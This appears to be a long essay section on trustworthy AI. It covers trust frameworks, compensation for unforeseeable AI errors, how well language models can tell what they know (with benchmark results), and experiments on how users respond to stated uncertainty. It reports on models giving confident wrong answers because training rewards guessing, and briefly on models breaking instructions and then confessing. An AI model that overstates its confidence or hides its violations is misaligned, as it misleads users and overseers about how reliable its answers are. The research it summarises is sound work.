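Certifying an aircraft also means accepting some risk, but few people think this makes trusting aircraft a mistake. The risk is extremely low, and the passengers who bear it also benefit from the flight. The objection is therefore strongest where a regulator tolerates frequent errors, or where one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit.

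In *The epistemologies of trust*, Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026) suggest why people can't agree on what "trustworthy AI" means. From discussions among heads of institutes at George Washington University, they identify four worldviews. The technocratic view treats trust as a matter of measurement, the relational view treats it as a social contract, the critical view sets trust against power, and the pragmatic view reduces it to everyday checking. The researchers call trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups share but interpret differently.

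Good accuracy figures might convince a technocrat that the insurer's system is trustworthy, but they wouldn't satisfy a customer who wants to know why the insurer should have so much power over her. *The epistemologies of trust* concludes that a framework for trustworthy AI should acknowledge these contradictions instead of picking one worldview. That seems sensible for a discussion, and it explains why better measurement hasn't ended the dispute. But an inspector has to pass or fail a system, so someone still has to decide which of the conflicting demands are binding.

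### Errors nobody could foresee

Even well-chosen rules and honest inspectors will miss some faults, which is why redress matters. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that AI makes some of these faults impossible to anticipate. They reject the goal of trustworthy AI and think people should instead trust the institutions that manage the technology. They suggest that trusting these institutions is as different from trusting AI as trusting a prison system is from trusting a prisoner. Most people should be able to take the regulation of AI for granted, in Nguyen's sense, but those who decide how to use or regulate it should never stop questioning it.

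The philosopher Fei Song takes a similar position in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), arguing that the technology must be reliable and the people and institutions around it must be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that such a network could still treat some groups unjustly, even if everyone in it meant well and every machine worked. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how the whole network treats people, as well as its individual parts.

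Rathkopf and Heinrichs begin with an oncologist and an AI system that disagree about whether a patient should have chemotherapy. The oncologist gets 950 judgements in 1,000 right, and the system gets 990. They argue that the system's higher score doesn't necessarily make it the better guide, because the counts leave out how bad the errors are. They borrow Paul Humphreys's example of a man called Roger, who is nearly always right about pictures of cubes but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. A mistake like that would make people doubt his other judgements too, despite his excellent score.

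They define a strange error as an answer that is wildly wrong by human standards and results from some detail of the input that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant. In a famous case, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such errors also occur when nobody has tampered with the input. A system that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions might mistake a brain tumour for meningitis because of some obscure pattern in a scan.

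Blame usually requires that someone knew what was likely to go wrong, or should have found out. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers can't predict strange errors, because people and machines treat different things as similar. More diligence wouldn't help engineers predict them, since nobody yet has a theory of when these errors occur. Testing more cases can reveal some of them but can't rule out the rest. A rule against systems that make strange errors might also exclude the most accurate systems. They conclude that victims need a way to get compensation that doesn't depend on finding someone to blame.

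Rathkopf and Heinrichs still hold engineers culpable for ordinary errors that careful testing would have revealed. They also think anyone who knows that strange errors occur can be at fault for ignoring or hiding the risk. They therefore want compensation schemes to run alongside efforts to hold bad actors liable.

That qualification is especially important for assistants, because many of their harmful errors are ordinary. A wrong appeal deadline is dangerous because it looks just like a correct one, and every developer knows that assistants make such mistakes. A developer who did nothing about them would owe compensation and also deserve blame. The case for compensation without blame is strongest when a developer has tested thoroughly and warned users honestly, but the assistant still causes harm.

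Compensation of this kind already exists outside aviation. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring proof of negligence. For products sold from December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let people claim for injuries caused by defective software without proving negligence. They will generally still have to show that the software was defective, and it may be hard to show that one bad answer among millions of good ones was a defect.

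A scheme for AI would also need a sensible way to raise the money. If every developer paid the same levy, careful ones would subsidise careless ones, so the levy should probably rise with the harm a developer's systems cause. The woman with chest pain would still have to show that the assistant had told her to wait and that waiting had made her worse. For that she would need a record of the conversation, which may also contain things she wanted to keep private.

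## Can AI systems tell what they know from what they do not?

A regulator can order a developer to make its assistant flag doubtful answers, but the order achieves nothing if the assistant can't tell which answers are doubtful. Yona and colleagues' proposal has the same weakness, as does any design that relies on users checking only the flagged answers. If assistants lack this ability, safety has to come from other measures, such as a fixed rule that sends everyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency line.

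A language model has no built-in measure of how likely an answer is to be true, so researchers have to estimate its confidence indirectly. They do this in four main ways.

### How researchers measure confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to look at its token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. If "28" gets 0.9 after "The deadline in days is", the model seems fairly confident. But the probability measures how likely the model is to use that wording, which can differ from its confidence in the fact. A model that always gives the same deadline may still split its probability between "28 days" and "four weeks", and so look less certain than it is.

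Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, or show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. This works on any assistant, even if the company does not release token probabilities. But the reply is only more text, and the model may have learned to produce replies that sound suitably modest.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Finally, researchers can train a probe on the model's internal activity, using questions with known answers. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial assistants.

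Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, is a refined version of the repetition method. Suppose someone asks an assistant how long she has to appeal. The tester puts the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and gets "28 days" four times, "four weeks" twice, "21 days" three times and "14 days" once. A language model then compares the answers and groups together any that imply each other. "28 days" and "four weeks" go together, which leaves groups of six, three and one. The entropy measures how spread out the groups are:

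H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

The entropy would be 0 bits if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if all ten had different meanings. Without the grouping step, the result would be 1.85 bits, because "28 days" and "four weeks" would count as different answers. A developer could have the assistant hedge or abstain whenever the entropy exceeds a cut-off. The method takes a lot of computation, since it needs ten answers to judge one, and it misses any error that the assistant repeats.

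### Good calibration, weaker discrimination

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and could often judge whether their own answers were true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training but less well calibrated on new kinds. Those models are now very old, but later work has found the same pattern.

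Discrimination has been harder to achieve than calibration. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In the studies behind that range, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. The best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, while GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. An AUROC of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more trustworthy than a randomly chosen right one about a fifth of the time.

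GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are from 2023 and 2024, so the range is weak evidence about the best current models. The AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions are about capital cities and half about minor nineteenth-century officials, a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well by the type of question alone. Separating them is much harder when every question is obscure, which may be why the figure for biographies is so low.

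Yona and colleagues compared models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that Haas and colleagues published in 2025. They plotted the share of all questions that each model answered correctly against the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. The two shares are equal for a model that attempts every question, and they were nearly equal for most frontier models. The models that made fewer errors mostly did so by refusing more questions, and no model did very well on both measures. Yona and colleagues conjecture that current models can't do very well on both, though another possible explanation is that developers hadn't tried very hard to achieve this.

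Mathematical results also suggest limits, but they don't rule out a model that recognises its own gaps. Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods about facts that it can't infer from other facts, and other theorems show that no model can learn every truth. But a program that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood. Researchers therefore have to measure how well a model can recognise its gaps without withholding most of its right answers.

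### Reasoning and the urge to answer

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, tested 20 leading models on questions they should decline to answer. Some questions had no known answer, some left out necessary information and others rested on a false premise. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

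Yona and colleagues blame reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching an answer, so it learns to persist and may end up rationalising a wrong one. This seems plausible, and it would mean that developers could at least partly correct the fault by changing what they reward. AbstentionBench also tests something broader than factual self-knowledge. For example, someone who asks "Can I still appeal?" without naming the court has left out a fact that the assistant needs. An assistant could be very good at noticing such omissions and still fail to detect that it has misremembered the deadline.

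### A test that penalises guessing

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a benchmark that takes marks off for wrong answers. It had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health and law. One asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong. The models can't look anything up, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident. The score is

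100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. A model that gets everything right scores 100, and one that gets everything wrong scores −100. A model scores 0 if it gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or if it never answers at all.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that refused every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly (39%, against 36% for Claude), but it also answered more of them wrongly (about 49%, against about 31%).

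Jackson and colleagues also report an easily misread "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, i/(p + i + a). A wrong answer counts in full even if the model hedged it. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26%, and they class it among the more reliable models. But it got only 16% of the questions right, so it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones per 100 questions, and anyone who believed all its answers would have been misled more often than not.

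Scores have risen a great deal since then. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the share of wrong answers in the table below can be calculated from the published figures. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Net score | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
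| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 16 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 43 | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 7% |

Some of these gains came from knowledge. When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its score mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, published results in early 2026 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost exactly as many questions right as its predecessor but only 22% wrong, down from 40%. If the two models knew the same facts, the newer one declined about 19 questions in 100 that the older one would have answered, and about 18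 of those answers would have been wrong. Declining 19 at random would have removed only about eight wrong answers and lost 11 right ones. The newer model therefore seems better at telling which of its answers would be wrong, and not just more willing to decline.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model so far and a hallucination rate of 86%.

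Among models released in the second half of 2026, the early gains in score came mostly from greater knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 scored seven points more than Opus 4.8, even though its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. A model that guesses more readily can improve its net score only by having more knowledge. Fable 5.1 also gave slightly more right answers than Fable 5, and slightly more wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra then topped the list with 44, a lead of one point, according to Artificial Analysis. It wasn't among the three most accurate entries, so it must have beaten Fable 5.1 by making fewer errors.

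The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy and kept 3,000. Its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. It gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1, about 59% against 68%, but makes only about a fifth as many errors.

This could reflect better self-knowledge or only more caution, and the leaderboard doesn't show the withheld answers that would settle it. Suppose Carbon would also get 68% right if it had to answer everything. Then, out of 100 questions, it declined nine that it would have got right and 27 that it would have got wrong. It answered 87% of the questions it knew and declined 84% of those it didn't. For a yes-or-no decision, the AUROC is the average of these two percentages, or about 0.86. That is slightly above the range that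 Yona and colleagues found, and a graded confidence score from the same model could score higher. But if Carbon would really get 75% right, it declined many more questions that it would have got right, and the AUROC falls to about 0.8.

Memorised questions probably don't explain the scores, because Artificial Analysis found that results on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. Caution explains some of the scores. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score isn't in the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

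Even Carbon's result covers only short questions with one precise answer. Jackson and colleagues found at launch that different companies' models led in different fields, so a good overall score doesn't guarantee good judgement about, say, appeal deadlines. Artificial Analysis has also given developers only a modest reason to improve, because accuracy on this test makes up 10% of its overall index and avoiding hallucination 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

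### How post-training distorts confidence

Developers first train a model to predict text, then post-train it, rewarding replies that people or automatic graders approve of. Models seem to be well calibrated after the first stage, and the overconfidence that Yona and colleagues describe develops during the second.

Suppose, for example, that after the first stage a model gives "28 days" a probability of 60% and "21 days" 40%, and that these figures match its real chances of being right, since predicting text rewards accurate probabilities. The model is then trained with a grader that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model picks each answer as often as its probability suggests, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always picks "28 days", it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes it to pick "28 days" every time.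 Its token probabilities and its repeated answers will then both suggest near certainty, although it is still wrong 40% of the time.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but much less closely afterwards. The damage may be partly superficial, because Kadavath and colleagues could largely repair a post-trained model's calibration by flattening all its probabilities by the same amount. If post-training turns 60% into 90% and 80% into 99%, the figures are wrong but their order is intact, so discrimination doesn't suffer. Information disappears only when the model becomes equally certain of everything. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that when post-trained assistants were asked for a percentage, the figures they gave were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

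If the grader instead gives a point for a right answer, deducts a point for a wrong one, and gives zero for abstaining, the model gains on average by answering when it is 60% sure and loses by answering when it is 40% sure. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained to admit ignorance was right considerably more often on the questions it still attempted. Similar training may explain the jump between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although test scores can't establish that.

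### Self-access or a learned style

When an assistant writes "I'm not sure about this", it may be drawing on its own internal state, or it may have learned that people hedge on questions of this kind. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare. This rule would produce a respectable AUROC, since models do know less about rare things, but it would fail when the model knew a lot about an obscure subject or had never properly learned the answer to a familiar question. Appeal deadlines are a common topic, so an assistant that judged by familiarity might not hedge on them at all.

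For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, an AI system that uses a reliable rule of thumb to judge its answers is nearly as useful as one that can examine what it knows. The difference matters when conditions change, because a rule learned on one kind of question may not hold for another. It also matters to developers, who could otherwise spend years training assistants to sound thoughtful without improving their access to what they know.

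Binder and colleagues tested for self-access by training one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether its answer would be an even number. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, even when the second was more capable in general, which suggests that the first had information about itself that wasn't in the training examples. But the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and the model might get it just by working out its answer silently and then describing it. This is a limited form of self-access, and a model that can predict its answer may still be unable to tell whether that answer is true.

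Other comparisons provide evidence against self-access. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that a model trained to estimate its own uncertainty could often estimate other models' uncertainty too. This suggests that the model was judging the difficulty of the question more than examining its own knowledge. In 2025, Song and colleagues asked models about grammar and found that a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model.

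In his 2025 concept injection experiments, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report their own internal states by changing those states directly. He recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as bread, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Because he knew what he had added, he could check the reply against the model's internal state. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable settings, and it almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. In some trials it reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

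Concept injection is the best evidence that models can sometimes report on their internal states, but also evidence that they usually fail to, even when the state is strong and artificial. Nobody has shown that the same ability underlies an assistant's remarks about its uncertainty.

Ackerman (2026) studied models' choices rather than their self-reports. In one of his games, a model can answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate of known ability. A model that can detect its own confidence should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Leading models released since early 2024 did this better than chance, and recent ones did it better than older ones. But this ability was coarse and depended on the setting. Games like this are closer than self-reports to what an assistant has to do in practice, such as deciding whether to answer a question or send someone to a doctor.

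The confession experiments show that an apparent gain in honesty can be narrow. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had broken any instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, so admitting a fault carried no penalty. The model learned to admit deliberate violations but not factual errors. Yona and colleagues infer from this that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

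That inference seems right for mistakes that the model fully believes. A model that cheats on a task has a trace of the cheating in its reasoning, but one that makes a sincere mistake has nothing to confess. Many factual errors are guesses, though, and a guess may well leave a trace, such as weaker or conflicting signals. The model's failure to confess to guesses could equally be a result of what its training rewarded. An experiment that scored confessions separately for guesses and firmly held errors would help distinguish the two explanations.

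### The case that the gap will close

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' internal activity could often be used to identify a right answer that the models rarely or never gave. If so, a good enough probe might catch even an error that the assistant repeats every time, which semantic entropy can't do. Optimists who expect better probes to close the gap can cite this result, the studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better, and now Gemini 4 Carbon.

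The latest scores weaken Yona and colleagues' evidence against such optimism. It is no longer safe to assume that an assistant must either answer nearly everything or refuse a large share of the questions it could answer correctly. However, even if Carbon's AUROC is as high as 0.86, it is well below the 0.95 at which the loss of correct answers becomes negligible in their simulation.

Testers could partly settle the dispute by making a model such as Carbon answer every question, including those it declined, and recording its confidence in each answer. They could then plot how many right answers remain at each error rate, as Yona and colleagues recommend. The optimists would be right if a new model or probe kept more right answers than its predecessors at every error rate and reached an AUROC of about 0.95. The test would have to use obscure facts from subjects that developers hadn't used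 to train or tune the confidence signal, and compare questions of similar difficulty, so that the model or probe couldn't succeed by spotting the hard ones. The errors would also have to include some that the model makes consistently, such as giving an old appeal deadline that changed after most of its training text was written.

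## Do people rely on AI more wisely when it states its uncertainty?

Even if a future assistant passes that test and marks nearly all its doubtful answers, a mark protects a user only if she notices it, reads it correctly and acts on it, and some people will fail at each step. If seven in ten users notice a warning beside a wrong appeal deadline, seven in ten of those understand it, and seven in ten of those look up the deadline, only about a third of all users avoid the mistake.

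### Noticing the signal

We can learn little from experiments about whether people notice an AI's statement of uncertainty, because researchers usually make participants look at it. In June 2025, for example, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer and kept them on the page for at least 30 seconds (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Someone reading on her phone at night may spend much less time on a warning.

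Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 users, of whom 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice and 77% said the same of legal advice. But when users checked an answer, they mostly searched online or looked at the sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the methods they used. So few users will see a confidence signal if they have to ask for it.

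Making the signal bigger doesn't obviously help. In the screenshot experiment, some people saw a small label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence", and others saw the same information in a conspicuous bubble. The bubble didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the answer was, and those who saw it liked the chatbot slightly less.

### Reading it correctly

People disagree about what a confidence figure means. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young users, some took a figure such as 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

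Expressing uncertainty in words has a similar problem. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with various phrases. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, so they understood the extremes. Between these, small changes in wording made a large difference. People relied on "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time, but on "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time. Models also use such phrases inconsistently, as Liu and Cohan found, so both the model's choice of hedge and the reader's interpretation of it can go wrong.

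People also judge an answer's reliability by unintended cues. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers. It measured a calibration gap, which is the difference between the two, and a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the models' confidence narrowed both gaps.

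This is encouraging because it suggests that people can make use of honest statements of uncertainty. It also means that a developer could hedge an answer and then undo the hedge's effect with a long, fluent explanation.

The screenshot experiment shows how much people depend on such cues when they don't know the subject. One question asked about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The right answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Across all topics, people rated right answers about 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones on a five-point scale, and the difference between answers marked as high-confidence and low-confidence was about the same.

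### Acting on it

People can read a model's stated uncertainty correctly, act on it and still gain nothing. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers made a prediction, consulted a model, and then chose between its prediction and their own. They earned 5 cents for each right choice and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

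Workers who saw the model's confidence figures relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see them relied on it about equally often regardless of its confidence. The figures made reliance more appropriate, but they didn't make the workers' final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. The model was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%. The workers did worse on average even where the model's confidence was lowest, so a worker who rejected a doubtful prediction usually had no better one to replace it with.

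Confidence scores also may not improve decisions because people can't tell right answers from wrong ones when both have the same score (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026).

People might do better if they could look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in 2023, half of which were right. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For another, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the last, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

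| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% (without seeing it) | 74% | – |

First-person doubt significantly improved people's accuracy. Impersonal doubt seemed to help a little, but the difference could have been chance.

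Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still helped people reject wrong answers. Since half the AI's answers were right, the averages imply that people who saw no hedges accepted roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers, while people who saw first-person hedges accepted about half. Both groups accepted nearly all the right answers.

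The hedges were random, so people can't have learned from them which answers were wrong. They presumably found out by checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching for themselves on 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both kinds, which suggests that the hedges also made them more careful in general. A hedge can therefore usefully prompt people to check, even if it is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

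However, the people with no AI did just as well as those who saw the AI express doubt in the first person. Nearly all of the people with no AI (93%) searched the web, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges. The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, and its hedges only made up for the harm it had done.

A more recent experiment with a similar design found no benefit from showing uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people, nearly all graduates, medical questions along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Half the answers were wrong, and people could open the links in them or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw it shown as a bar for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

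None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The shading made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%. The percentages for each step made people check less. Those who saw the percentages opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the display as a substitute for checking.

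The two results may be compatible. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't calibrate the uncertainty figures, and such figures are often too low even when the answer is wrong. The shading came from token probabilities, which are an imperfect measure of the model's confidence in a fact. Their participants also seem to have been warier from the start, so a prompt to check would have made less difference. Checking didn't always work, either. One person reported verifying every answer carefully and felt very confident, but got only half right.

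Some people know that an AI system may be wrong and use it anyway. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but asked AI more often, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One said that AI was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Eight students are too few to show how common this is, but an assistant that states its uncertainty would only tell such people what they already think. They also need another source of help at that hour, and the assistant can point them to one when it exists, as when it reminds the woman with chest pain that she can call the emergency line.

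### Disclaimers and labels

The makers of the main assistants warn users that the system can make mistakes. If the same warning appears under every answer, it carries no information about any of them. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. A user should think each answer has an 80% chance of being right, whether or not she has read the warning. By contrast, Assistant B in the earlier example flagged 25 of its 100 answers. Of the flagged answers, 40% were right, compared with 93% of the rest, so its user had a reason to treat the flagged ones differently.

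A disclaimer can still teach new users something about the system as a whole. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which statements about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. But users may soon learn about these limitations without a disclaimer. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of users said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month. Disclaimers may also be less noticeable than the hedges in Kim and colleagues' study, which appeared on only half the answers, because a disclaimer applies to every answer.

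The label "trustworthy" also stays the same for every answer a product gives. Ryan worried that the word would lead people to treat AI as a person and blame it instead of its makers. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested something close to this in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. They had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three short scenarios about systems that help drivers plan a route, park and steer.

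The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, held it accountable or felt confident about driving with it. People who read "trustworthy" did rate the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but these were the only two differences among 13 comparisons, so they may be partly due to chance. Dorsch and Deroy had predicted that the label would *lower* ratings of benevolence. If the effect on benevolence is real, it supports Ryan's worry that the word makes machines seem human. The experiment doesn't support his worry about blame, but it tested only a single exposure to the word, and repeated advertising might have a larger effect.

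### Whether admitting doubt costs credibility

A developer might fear that an assistant will seem incompetent if it admits doubt. Research on human experts suggests that whether it does depends partly on what people expect of experts. In Scientific American's *How Humility Can Restore Trust in Expertise*, the organisational researchers Benjamin Walker and Lauren Keating describe studies in which most people associated expertise with exceptional knowledge, and only a few with admitting ignorance.

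Walker and Keating then showed 200 managers one of three videos and asked them to imagine working with a legal specialist who was open about the limits of his expertise. Managers who had watched a video praising humble experts rated him more highly than those who had watched one about confident experts or negotiation. This suggests that people can learn to value an admission of doubt, at least for a short time. It doesn't show that the managers would have rated him above a confident specialist, since everyone rated the same humble one.

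Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence about AI. First-person expressions of doubt had no significant effect on people's beliefs about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity, which averaged 3.86 out of 5 when the system expressed doubt and 3.90 when it didn't. But the doubt made people less keen to use the system, as the last column of the table shows.

This supports the commercial objection that users prefer confident answers. Doubt expressed impersonally didn't put people off, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy either. If a company chose its wording by asking people which system they preferred, it would probably reject the version that helped them most, an incentive much like the one to flatter users.

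Companies also have a reason to hedge, because confident mistakes can reduce users' trust. After people in the screenshot experiment had rated the chatbot, Warren and colleagues told them whether its answer was right. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale if it was right and fell by about 1.4 if it was wrong, and signals of high confidence on wrong answers were especially damaging to trust. But a company loses trust this way only when users discover the errors. The people in the experiment learned the truth within minutes, while someone with a wrong appeal deadline may not find out for weeks, and someone who gets poor advice about a minor illness may recover and never find out.

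A better reply to the objection is to attach the doubt to one claim, such as a date, instead of the whole answer, as Yona and colleagues suggest. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees proposed something similar, with the doubtful parts in bold.

The evidence is mixed. Warren and colleagues cite one experiment in which highlighting parts of an answer according to how factual they were made the answer easier to verify and increased trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The red shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tried increased agreement without improving accuracy. However, it is a poor test of whether stating uncertainty helps, because shading scattered across a paragraph, which some people found distracting, is very different from a plain sentence saying that one date is uncertain.

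### Which formats suit which users

The evidence for stating uncertainty as a number is strongest for people who make many similar decisions and find out how they turned out. The workers in Zhang and colleagues' study had 20 practice cases and got feedback after every prediction, so they could learn what "eight times out of ten" meant in practice. An Allegheny call screener is in a somewhat similar position and also has information about a family that the tool lacks, so seeing that a score is uncertain could help her make a better decision. Someone asking about the only appeal she will ever make can't learn from experience what the number means.

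Of the ways an AI can state its uncertainty, first-person wording has the best evidence so far of helping members of the public rely on AI more wisely, provided that people can look up the answer. That evidence comes mainly from one experiment with answers from 2023, and the benefit would presumably be smaller with an assistant that was rarely wrong.

Highlighting seems to suit people who can judge the highlighted part for themselves. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers finished tasks faster when the system highlighted the code they would probably need to edit. A programmer can check a suspect line by reading and running it, but a patient who sees a drug's name shaded red has no comparable way to check it.

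Sources help people who read them. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes another in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But many people don't read the sources, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened links for about a third of the questions but said they had used them for about two-thirds. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred seeing the relevant passage beside the claim to getting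 a bare link. This would save people from opening the page, so a solicitor could quickly compare the deadline with the rule.

When an AI says it is uncertain, people who can't check its answer need to know what to do next. The medical answers in the screenshot experiment advised people to consult a health professional, but Warren and colleagues asked participants only what they thought of the chatbot, not whether they would have followed the advice.

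## How the criteria become tests and answering rules

The designer of an assistant has to decide when it should answer plainly, when it should give a warning and when it should decline. The decision depends on how likely an answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### When to answer

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, silence is worth 0 and an error costs her *c*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. That is better than silence only if

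p > c/(1 + c)

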